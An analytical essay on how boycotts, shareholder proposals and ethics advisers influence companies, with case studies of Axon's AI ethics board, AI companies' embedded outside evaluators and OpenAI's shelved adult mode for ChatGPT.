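In the 2011 study, King estimated how boycotts affected share prices. The study predicted each company's return from how its shares had moved with the stock market in the past, then compared that prediction with the actual return over the two days after the boycott began. On average, returns fell short by a little under half a percent, or about $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. Results varied widely, and many targets' shares did better than predicted.

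The size of the campaign group, demonstrations and celebrity support made no detectable difference to this first reaction. It depended more on the company's size and reputation. Large companies lost more, while those that ranked well in *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired companies lost less, perhaps because investors trusted them to cope. Together, all the factors King measured explained only 19 percent of the variation in the reaction.

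Campaigners had more influence over the press. Boycotts by the largest organisations got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as boycotts by informal groups, and a celebrity's endorsement nearly quadrupled it. The amounts were small, though. The average target got only 0.6 further articles in the five newspapers over six months, and no target got more than six. But coverage seemed to do more damage as it accumulated. For every article that had already appeared, a new day of coverage took roughly another 0.6 percentage points off the share price.

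The shares of the most admired companies held up best on the first day, but those companies got more than four times as much follow-up coverage as companies that were not on *Fortune*'s list.

King also included religious motivation as a factor and found no detectable effect on share prices or press coverage. This is some evidence that religious complaints disrupt companies no more than secular ones. It is weak evidence about whether a bishop's support helps, because King classified boycotts by what the campaigners objected to, not by who led them.

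Protest also seems to work better when combined with other pressure. In the broad campaigns that activist groups ran against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s, far-reaching protest helped when the company was highly visible and either the government or the press was also pressing it to change. Campaigns succeeded in several ways, so no single tactic was always necessary. Equifax, for example, gave up its mailing lists after the MarketPlace protest, while New York's attorney general was also pressing it.

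Most of this evidence predates social media, which has made boycotts easier to announce and perhaps easier to ignore. In 2017 King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that so many campaigns were competing for attention that a company might do better to "wait it out". Opponents of a boycott can also organise. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* describes a study by Anna Tuchman, a marketing professor, and two colleagues of one company whose sales rose because its supporters bought so much in response to a boycott.

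### Announcements of good works

A company facing a boycott can also try to shift attention to its good works. McDonnell and King tested this by counting companies' press releases about charity, the environment, education and similar good works in the six months before and after a boycott began. They studied 195 boycotts, which gave them 221 pairs of a boycott and a company. They matched each company with one that was not facing a boycott but was similar in size, reputation and the number of such press releases it had issued.

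The boycotted companies averaged 2.4 prosocial claims before the boycott and 3.4 after it, while the average for the matched companies fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. McDonnell and King adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for how many other press releases each one issued, and their estimate implies that a boycott raised the rate of prosocial claims by nearly 60 percent. Among the boycotted companies, each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate.

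None of the press releases mentioned the boycott. Claims made after the boycott were no more likely than earlier ones to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. Companies may still have given more in total, because they made more announcements.

Companies that already publicised their good works generally publicised them the most when attacked. Highly admired companies with a long record of such claims were an exception, and added fewer new ones. McDonnell and King think these companies felt protected by the image they had already built.

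In absolute terms the effect is small, about one extra press release per company in six months. But the study compares the targets with similar companies, which gives an idea of what the targets would have done if left alone. That makes it one of the better pieces of evidence in the field. The estimates of how often boycotts win concessions have no such comparison. The study doesn't show that the press releases placated anyone, or that companies issued them instead of making concessions. A burst of good news from a company under pressure is normal, and it is poor evidence that the company is about to change what people are complaining about.

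### Committees and responsibility reports

Some companies defend themselves with measures that last longer than a press release, such as a board committee to oversee social issues or a social responsibility report. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009 to see which ones adopted these measures, then tested whether the measures made a company more open to later demands.

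They measured openness by how a company treated shareholder proposals on social issues. A company could agree to a proposal so that investors withdrew it, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, for permission to leave it off the ballot. Scores ranged from −1 for a company that tried to exclude every proposal to 1 for a company that agreed to every proposal. If P is the number of proposals a company agreed to, N the number it tried to exclude and V the number it received, the score was (P² − PN)/V² when P was larger than N, (PN − N²)/V² when N was larger, and zero when they were equal. For example, a company that agreed to three of four proposals and tried to exclude the other would score (9 − 3)/16, or about 0.4.

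Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to set up a social responsibility committee or publish a social responsibility report. They then became more open to activists' demands than similar companies that had done neither. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that critics can compare a company's conduct with the facts in its report, and that particular directors have reason to worry about being blamed once there is a committee. Nike resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, then adopted both measures in 2001. Over two decades, it agreed to all but two of the social proposals it received.

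Few of the reports appear to have been concessions to shareholders who had asked for them. The researchers found 194 proposals asking for such a report but only three cases in which a company published its first one the following year.

Greater openness does not prove that companies changed what they did. Agreeing to a proposal raises the openness score even if the proposal asks only for more information. A new chief executive who wanted better relations with critics might also set up a committee and agree to more proposals, and matching companies on their past records would not fully rule out this explanation. The result may not apply to outside advisers, because a committee of directors belongs to the body that runs the company, whereas the members of Axon's first ethics board could only advise and resign.

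### What religious investors obtain

Shareholders almost never win a vote on a social issue. McDonnell and colleagues cite a count in which four of 1,181 proposals at 250 of the largest American companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. Investors get more by negotiating before the vote. In a withdrawal agreement, they drop the proposal in exchange for the company's commitment to their main requests.

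The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) has coordinated this work since 1971. It began as a coalition of religious organisations but now includes campaign groups, secular funds and a bank, so its results can't be credited to churches alone. The totals below come from ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change 2024* (2024) and its recaps for the next two years, both titled *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2025 and 2026). The last column excludes proposals on corporate governance, such as the rules for electing directors.

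| Year | Proposals | Withdrawal agreements | Success rate | Rate without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | nearly 400 | 85 | about 21% | not available |
| 2025 | 347 | 66 | 19% | 23% |
| 2026 | 436 | 58 | 13% | 28% |

The overall rate fell sharply in 2026, but mainly because the mix of proposals changed. Governance proposals rose from 87 to 255, and a single member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of them. On social and environmental subjects the members filed fewer proposals and won 51 agreements instead of 59, so their success rate went up. (The 28 percent may be a little high, because ICCR counts seven governance agreements in its chart but names more companies than that in its examples.)

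Most of the 2026 agreements with religious investors that ICCR features concern disclosure or policy wording. The Sisters of St. Francis of Philadelphia asked the catering company Aramark to develop a pay policy ensuring all its employees a living wage, and Aramark committed to disclose more about hourly wages. United Church Funds persuaded the drug company Incyte to publish a statement on how its board oversees lobbying. Mercy Investment Services obtained a commitment from another drug company, Gilead, to add the right to health to its human rights policy.

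These agreements may be useful later, but they rank near the bottom of the scale from words to withdrawn products. The year before, the Presbyterian Church (USA) got somewhat further with the discount chain Dollar General, which promised to add to the list of chemicals it restricts. Two grocery chains, Albertsons and Sprouts, made a concrete decision in 2026 when they agreed to require certification that their avocados did not come from recently deforested land. The investor behind that agreement was Amalgamated Bank. The avocado rule and the Incyte statement count equally in a success rate.

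ICCR says that progress most often comes from continuing dialogue, and that its members file proposals when talks stall. If so, the success rate covers only the harder cases, and the coalition's total influence is larger than the table suggests. Outsiders can't check how much larger, and ICCR has an interest in believing that its private conversations work.

### Whether companies kept their promises

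In 2021, Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on climate change, tracked 151 climate proposals. Investors withdrew 70 of them in return for commitments from the companies. *From Commitment to Implementation* (Berridge and Gerson, 2024) reports on the 66 commitments for which Ceres had enough information. Three years after making them, companies had fully or mostly kept 73 percent, partly kept 23 percent, and not met two at all.

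One success was at the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs. New York State's pension fund filed a proposal in late 2020, and the company set a goal of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by 25 percent by 2025. It met the goal early, although the Ceres figures don't show how far emissions would have fallen without the proposal.

Bank of America was one of the two failures. It had published a document saying it would stop financing fossil fuel development in the Arctic. The document later disappeared from public view, and the bank replaced its restrictions with "enhanced due diligence". In 2026 the bank promised Green Century, another ICCR member, that it would stop lending to companies that drive deforestation. ICCR calls this a major success, but given what happened to the Arctic promise, it would be sensible to wait a few years before counting it as one.

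Companies kept their negotiated promises somewhat better than they carried out proposals that shareholders had passed by majority vote. They fully or mostly implemented 61 percent of the 18 climate proposals that won a majority in 2021. The sample is small, but the gap makes sense, because a company negotiating an agreement can refuse terms it dislikes. Companies may therefore have kept so many promises partly because the promises were modest.

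Ceres told its supporters that the analysis came mainly from assessments by the shareholders who had filed the proposals. These shareholders knew the details better than anyone else, but they had a stake in the result because they were judging their own campaigns. An independent assessor might have rated some of the "mostly" kept promises as "partly" kept.

Ceres also picked an unusually good year for climate proposals, with a record number of majority votes. According to Ballotpedia's *Shareholder proposal withdrawals drop to 10-year low (2024)* (2024), 44 percent of environmental, social and governance proposals were withdrawn or otherwise never reached a vote in 2020–2022, compared with 29 percent in 2024. Companies made the 2021 promises under heavy investor pressure, and three years is a short time to test whether the promises will outlast it. Monsanto, for example, did not start describing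 its promise on sterile seeds more narrowly until about six years after making it.

### New rules and proposals on AI

American regulators have since made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. During the 2025 season, the SEC's staff issued guidance that let companies exclude more environmental and social proposals. Companies challenged 47 percent of the proposals from ICCR's members that year, up from 17 percent the year before. In November 2025, the staff stopped ruling on most of these disputes, which left companies to decide what they could exclude.

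Investors have filed far fewer proposals since then. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026) counts 605 environmental and social proposals by mid-2024, 482 a year later and 275 in 2026, a fall of 55 percent in two years. The rules are probably only part of the reason. The Forum's *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* also cites the backlash against environmental and social investing, and the success of earlier proposals in getting what they asked for.

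Companies now have more freedom to exclude shareholder proposals, but they excluded a slightly smaller share of the ICCR members' proposals in 2026 (97, or 22 percent) than in 2025 (24 percent). Fear of being sued may explain this, because a company can no longer point to a ruling from the SEC's staff. Fenwick & West's *Six Companies Sued for Excluding Shareholder Proposals from 2026 Proxy Materials* describes a lawsuit by New York City pension funds that ended with AT&T putting their proposal on workforce diversity back on the ballot. Axon settled a similar suit over political spending. Investors who can afford a lawyer still have some leverage, but a small religious order may not want to risk a lawsuit.

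Proposals on AI have produced modest results so far. ICCR features two agreements from 2026. The pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health agreed to disclose more about AI and to take steps to ensure that its board knows enough about AI and cybersecurity. Equifax, which once supplied the names for Lotus's database, agreed to disclose the risks and opportunities of its use of AI, including the effects on people. Two investors led the proposals: Open MIC, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and media, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. As ICCR describes the agreements, neither company promised to stop or change any particular use of AI.

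## What the cases have in common, and tests for a current engagement

About a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, but a church can't learn much from that figure about its chances with a particular company. Individual cases are more helpful, though they aren't a representative sample. In most of the cases where a company changed or dropped a product, it gave up something it could easily spare, and people it depended on, such as customers or engineers, were also unhappy.

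The table lists the cases roughly by date. The fifth column gives the best reason to think the same thing would have happened without the moral authority.

| Engagement | Open decision | Leverage | What changed | Strongest rival explanation | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Berg's committee and gene researchers, 1974 | Whether to go on with certain experiments | Colleagues' good opinion | Researchers and Eli Lilly paused | Fear of regulation | Weakening by 1976, when formal rules arrived |
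| Bishop Matthiesen and Pantex workers, 1981 | Whether to quit | None | At least one worker quit | Workers' own doubts | Not known |
| INFACT, churches and GE, 1986–93 | Whether to stay in nuclear weapons | Hospital orders and GE's image | GE sold the business | Shrinking defence budgets | Complete for GE, but the buyer carried on the work |
| Computer professionals and Lotus, 1990–91 | Whether to ship the consumer discs | Spreadsheet customers | Lotus cancelled the discs | Doubts about the whole venture | Lotus never shipped them, but others sold similar data by 2000 |
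| Computer professionals and Equifax, 1991 | Whether to rent out names from credit files | Bad publicity | Equifax stopped | Pressure from New York's attorney general | Back in consumer lists by 2000, with a different database |
| Religious leaders and gene patents, 1995 | Whether to patent human genes | Almost none | Nothing known | – | – |
| Geron's ethics advisory board, 1998–99 | How to use stem cells already isolated | Its approval | Nothing known | – | – |
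| Privacy groups and Intel, 1999 | Whether chips reveal a serial number by default | Boycott | Intel offered software to turn the number off | Pressure from Congress | The next desktop chip left the number out |
| Gordon Conway and Monsanto, 1999 | Whether to sell sterile seed | Publicity that could hurt Monsanto's other crops | Promise not to sell it | Earlier campaigns and import bans | Held, though Monsanto narrowed the wording |
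| Global Network Initiative and its members, since 2008 | Mostly routine government requests | Assessment and expulsion | Better procedures, but no known product | Lawsuits and hearings | Companies can leave |
| Rights groups and Google's Dragonfly, 2018–19 | Whether to launch censored search in China | Press and Congress | Google ended the project | Google's own employees | Ended by 2019, with no permanent pledge |
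| Axon's board on face recognition, 2019 | Whether to sell it on body cameras | Publication | Promise not to sell it for the time being | Unreliable technology | Six years |
| Axon's board on the social media tool, by 2020 | Whether to offer the tool | Its approval | Axon withdrew it | None known | No known return |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | None | None | Nothing | – | Dissolved after nine days |
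| Axon's board on Taser drones, 2022 | Whether to build them | Resignations | Axon paused the project | Wider public criticism | Axon kept exploring the idea but had nothing for sale in 2023 |
| Biotechnology bodies and embryo-editing start-ups, 2025–26 | Whether to attempt edited babies | Access to specialists and tools | Promises about safety | American law and immature methods | Too early to judge |

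### Cheap concessions and needed allies

How much a company stood to lose by agreeing separates the successes from the failures better than anything else in the table. Monsanto gave up a product it did not have. Axon paused one that existed mostly as drawings, and Equifax's lists brought in 1.2 percent of its sales. GE's weapons business was profitable, but GE sold it for $3.05 billion. But a biotechnology company that renounced gene patents might have lost its investors, and a start-up founded to edit embryos would have no business left if it agreed not to edit them.

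When a change requires little sacrifice, companies are also more likely to make it without being asked. Outsiders therefore tend to get their way in the cases where it is hardest to show that they influenced the decision.

Most of the successful campaigns also had help from people the company needed. Lotus worried about spreadsheet buyers, and GE's medical division worried about Catholic hospitals. Google's own privacy team had cut off access to data the company needed to finish Dragonfly. The bishops who opposed gene patents did not have this kind of help.

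Some cases don't fit. Berg's committee and, on the social media tool, Axon's board each got a concrete decision without visible outside pressure, apparently because the people they advised found the advice convincing. Dragonfly doesn't fit the pattern of cheap concessions, because it would have taken Google back into an enormous market it had wanted enough to pursue in secret. Geron is the opposite exception. It could have changed a consent form at almost no cost, yet there is no known example of its advisers' objections leading it to change anything.

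These rows are a poor basis for estimating probabilities. Ten of the sixteen (63 percent) include a concrete decision, compared with roughly a quarter of the boycotts that researchers found by searching newspapers. The gap probably reflects which cases people remember and write about. The rows also aren't independent, since three concern the same board at Axon. Trying eight possible tests on sixteen cases also means some will fit by luck.

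### Tests that indicate influence

A test is useful for a current engagement only if an outsider can apply it before the outcome is known. Four of eight plausible tests concern whether the advisers have any influence.

The engagement should concern a named decision that the company has not yet made or could still reverse. Lotus's critics wanted to keep one set of discs off the market, whereas Google's council never had a decision to consider. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) calls the decision to release an AI model one of the most important points at which to intervene. The embryo-editing start-ups count against this test, because their decision is still open and the call for a moratorium has hardly affected them. An open decision makes influence possible but doesn't make it likely, so the test is mainly useful for ruling engagements out.

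Refusing the advice should also harm the company, ideally more than accepting it would. Lotus is again the clearest case, since it risked sales of its main product for the sake of a minor one. Schuett and colleagues list some ways to make refusal more damaging even when advisers have no legal power: the advisers can publish their decision or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. The 1974 pause counts against the test, because Berg's committee could threaten researchers with little more than their colleagues' disapproval. But Berg was asking fellow scientists for a short delay, and a bishop who asks a company to give up a profitable product should not expect the same response.

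A third sign is that the company has already given up something it wanted because of the same advisers. Monsanto's promise to Conway would not count, because Monsanto was not giving up something it wanted. Axon's withdrawal of its social media tool is better evidence, because Axon had developed the tool and no other reason for the withdrawal is known. Yet about two years later Axon overrode the same board on Taser drones, so a past sacrifice is good evidence that advisers have had influence but weaker evidence that they will have it next time.

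Finally, the company should not influence its advisers more than they influence it. Geron could cite theologians who had found its research acceptable, but the theologians could not name anything Geron had changed. An outsider can make the same comparison for a current engagement, and can check whether advisers have criticised the company less since they started meeting it. Conway's case counts against at least a strict version of this test, because he shared Monsanto's hopes for genetically modified crops, and that may be why the directors could accept his advice. The historical evidence is also thin, because nobody recorded what Geron's advisers thought before they joined. A bad result is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it isn't conclusive.

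### Tests that indicate only good procedure

The next three tests are worth applying because they determine how much outsiders can find out, though a company can satisfy all three and still ignore everything its advisers tell it.

Advisers should be free to publish their advice, without a non-disclosure agreement that silences them. Conway's demands were harder for Monsanto to ignore once the Rockefeller Foundation had made them public. However, the members who got Axon's social media tool withdrawn had signed non-disclosure agreements, which counts against this test.

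There are good arguments for quiet advice. Executives may be franker with people who won't quote them, and some information about AI is dangerous to publish. Schuett and colleagues note that boards inside a company learn more because their members know the people and the culture. Their example is an internal review committee at Google DeepMind that, according to the company, played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But they also note that insiders find it much harder to be adversarial, and that managers can disband an internal board whenever they like.

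Private advice may well work as often as public advice, but outsiders can't tell when it has worked, so an adviser who accepts secrecy should not expect much public credit for influence. Keeping a company's technology secret also needn't prevent the adviser from publicly giving an opinion of a product already on sale.

The company should not be the only one to choose, pay and dismiss the advisers, because independence makes their advice more believable. Lotus consulted a privacy expert before developing its discs and still faced the objection about credit files, which independent critics pressed in public. But Axon chose and paid its first board, and nine of its members resigned in protest. No company chose or paid the religious leaders who opposed gene patents, and they achieved nothing. The cases don't suggest that companies follow independent advice more often.

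Schuett and colleagues describe one board with much stronger protection, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions. Meta funds a trust several years in advance and the trust funds the board, so Meta cannot quickly cut off the money after a ruling it dislikes. A committee of the board selects later members. However, the board can rule on posts but not on whether Meta launches a product, and Meta appoints the trustees. Schuett and colleagues expect few AI companies to accept a board this strong, because it would take power away from them.

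The company should also answer advice in writing. In 2006, campaigners could hold Monsanto to its promise because they had the 1999 letter. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* says that Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products, but Axon's own statement ruled out only selling them on body cameras, and only for the time being. Without that written statement, people would have thought that Axon had conceded more than it had. Google's reply to the rights groups about Dragonfly counts against the test, because it was in writing but too vague to commit the company to anything.

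The remaining candidate, that advice should come before the company commits itself, fits Geron, whose advisers arrived after it had paid for its research, but not the other cases. Lotus cancelled its discs about two months before they were due to ship, and Google stopped Dragonfly after more than a year of work. Axon overrode its board even though the board had heard about the drones long before there was a product. Early advice is cheaper to follow, so companies should seek it. When judging influence, the only question about timing is whether the company can still change its decision.

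None of these tests directly identifies ethics washing, because that is a charge about motive. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use celebrity members to add "glamor" to a board. A council that passes only the procedural tests might be there for show or might be a sincere effort that has no effect. Crediting it with influence would be a mistake in either case. So would concluding that ethical advice is worthless, the overreaction that Bietti warned about.

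### Axon's board in May 2022

Suppose someone had applied these tests to Axon's board after it voted eight to four against a police trial of Taser drones but before the Uvalde shooting.

The decision was specific and still open. Axon had told the board about the project in 2021, according to a press release from the Policing Project (2023), and a year later it still had no product to sell.

As far as anyone could see, refusing the board's advice would have done Axon little harm, while accepting it would have meant giving up a possible new line of weapons. The members thought Axon might go ahead anyway and had worked out what controls it should then accept. According to a summary by the Policing Project, these included never releasing an autonomous weapon and requiring officers to try to calm a situation first. This was responsible planning, but it also showed Axon that the board could tolerate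 a refusal. Members could resign, but none is known to have warned Axon that they would.

Axon had previously given up something it wanted, the social media tool. In their resignation statement, published by the Policing Project, the members also say that Axon set up a coalition of community leaders because the board insisted that the community, not the police, should be Axon's ultimate customer. But they acknowledge that Axon sometimes rejected their advice. So the board narrowly passed this test.

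The main direction of influence is harder to judge. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that Axon had built the board's method for evaluating products into its development process, a real effect on the company. However, the board had spent a year designing safeguards for an armed drone that most members ended up opposing, and Axon could have cited that work to make the drone look more responsible. On balance, the board probably passed this test.

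On procedure the results were mostly poor:

- **Publication:** partly passed. In 2018 Axon had promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, and members were starting a report on the drones. But they had to keep a project confidential until Axon made it public.
- **Choice, pay and dismissal:** failed. Axon had picked and paid the first members, and it was free to replace the board, as it later did.
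- **Written answers:** failed on this decision. The Associated Press quotes a later statement in which Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that members had left before the company "heard or had a chance to address their technical questions".

The tests showed that the board had some past influence, weak procedural protection and no obvious way to penalize Axon for overriding it. An observer should have expected Axon to go ahead with at least a small trial. The tests gave no reason to expect that Axon would plan to put the drones in schools, or that it would announce the plan over the board's objections.

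The tests also didn't account for how quickly the consequences of refusing could grow. Nine resignations, together with public criticism, led Axon to pause within days. (EFF thanked people who had protested on social media as well as the board.) In hindsight, the members might have done better to tell Axon in May that they would leave if it bypassed them. This example can't confirm the tests, because they were partly based on it.

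### What AI companies now allow technical evaluators

AI companies have recently given outside specialists internal access to inspect their models and safety work. These evaluators assess whether a system is dangerous, not whether it is right to sell it, so they are not moral authorities. They also need far more technical access than a theologian would. The terms they work under are still a useful benchmark, because a company that lets evaluators publish criticism can hardly claim that it cannot let ethical advisers do the same.

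The most generous arrangement is at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, was getting "employee-like access". The update also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with tools similar to those used by the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

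That last power proved important in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they know where evidence is missing.

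OpenAI offered less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. It is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could be some of the results the public would most want to see. An unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company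 will get the whole report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

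Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

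Under one of these terms, Transluce will report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Ethical advisers could adopt the same term without seeing any trade secrets. A council of ethicists or clergy could report which product decisions it asked to discuss and which ones the company withheld.

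## OpenAI's well-being council and the shelved erotic chat feature

About a year before OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to its models, it set up a council of experts to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's well-being. In January 2026 the council unanimously objected to a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI told the members it would go ahead anyway, but in March it shelved the feature indefinitely. The council may have contributed a little to that decision, but OpenAI would probably have stopped without it, because investors, staff, lawsuits and unreliable age checks all gave it reasons to stop.

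### The council's members and Altman's post

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025. Its members were to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. But OpenAI also wrote in the announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council had no more power to block a product than Axon's board had. The announcement doesn't mention pay, confidentiality or any right to publish advice.

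The council had eight members, mostly researchers on technology and mental health. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, found a range of views in their earlier statements. Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had said that a bond with a machine could be better than no connection at all. Sara Johansen, who founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford, saw great potential in AI for mental health support. The psychologist Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, however, had written that using such unreliable technology among children and other vulnerable people was "of immense ethical concern".

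None of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention, although a lawsuit had accused ChatGPT of acting as a teenager's "suicide coach". Dozens of suicide prevention experts had urged OpenAI a month earlier to consult people with that background. De Choudhury probably came closest, having noted in a 2023 study that therapy chatbots detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time.

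Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Two months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), he had said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar". He now argued that giving adults a lot of freedom in how they used AI was an important part of the company's mission. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had also suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

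Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said Altman's remark was unplanned and surprised the company's own public relations team. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI created the council as cover for the erotica, though the timing suggests it. The post is better evidence that Altman did not think to consult the council. It had met once, the week before, mainly to get to know the teams it would advise, yet Altman was already saying that OpenAI could safely relax most of its restrictions.

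### The January objection

The Wall Street Journal revealed the council's objection in March 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives the fullest summary of that report. All the council's members opposed the feature, by then called "adult mode", when OpenAI briefed them on it in January. They argued that erotic chats could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning, so the members may not have voted formally.

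The eight members of OpenAI's council held different views of chatbots, but all agreed that the company should not launch the erotic chat feature its chief executive had announced. OpenAI chose every member, and their opposition makes it unlikely that it picked them for their compliance. Geron's ethics board was also unanimous, but it approved research the company was already paying for.

OpenAI did take some account of the risks. Adult mode would produce only text, with no erotic images, voice or video. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* adds that OpenAI said it was training its models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence and to encourage users to maintain their relationships with other people. The company also planned to study the long-term effects.

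Better age checks could have met the council's objection about minors, but they would not have helped adults who became dependent on the chatbot. The evidence on dependence was also weaker, and De Choudhury's earlier comment shows why reasonable people might disagree about it. A company could therefore have accepted the objection about minors while disputing the one about dependence.

OpenAI's own tests supported the concern that minors could get into erotic chats. ChatGPT estimates whether someone is under 18 from the way they use it, and at one point it misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could have let as many as 12 million of them into erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

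### From postponement to shelving

OpenAI kept working on the feature after the January briefing. In February, Android Authority found evidence of a "Naughty chats" option in development. OpenAI had already missed its December date, and in early March it postponed the launch again. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as gains in intelligence and personalisation. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

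People inside the company had more doubts than this suggested. According to Business Today (2026), the Financial Times later reported that the delay came amid a debate over whether to scrap the feature entirely. The council's warning may have contributed to that debate. Press coverage of the warning can't have started it, because the Journal's story appeared only around the middle of the month. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 16 March.

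On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, and the company confirmed it. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". It had previously mentioned studying long-term effects, but alongside the product.

OpenAI did not promise never to offer the feature. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions applied. The decision had held for five months, which is too short to say much about whether it will last. Other companies can also offer what one company drops, as happened with consumer data after Lotus cancelled its discs. A futurist quoted in Axios' *AI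 distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) expected the retreat of large AI companies to open the market to smaller ones.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The engineers had trouble building the feature. They had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they trained new ones on material that included it, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the age checks still had an error rate above ten percent in late March. These problems would explain a delay better than an indefinite halt, because OpenAI had known about its imperfect age checks and seemed willing to accept them.

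The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and says this objection may have been decisive. These investors were alarmed by a scandal at xAI, a competitor whose chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of real people, including children. Investors' opinions mattered more than usual because OpenAI appeared to be preparing to sell shares to the public.

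Some employees questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left over it. Staff had also raised several of the council's concerns, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, so outsiders can't assume that a manager who worried about dependence got the idea from the council.

OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In the week of the decision, it told investors that the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business. Adult mode would have deepened the kind of attachment that the families' lawyers were describing in court. The Federal Trade Commission was also asking how chatbots affected children.

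OpenAI was dropping other consumer projects too. It closed Sora, its video app, in the same week and was scaling back shopping inside ChatGPT to concentrate on coding assistants and other business tools. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), said the first explanation to consider was "simply a pure business decision", much like closing Sora. The comparison is useful because nothing suggests the council had objected to Sora, just as no campaign explained General Electric's sale of its consumer electronics business. But it is imperfect because Sora used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it earned, and erotic text would presumably have needed much less.

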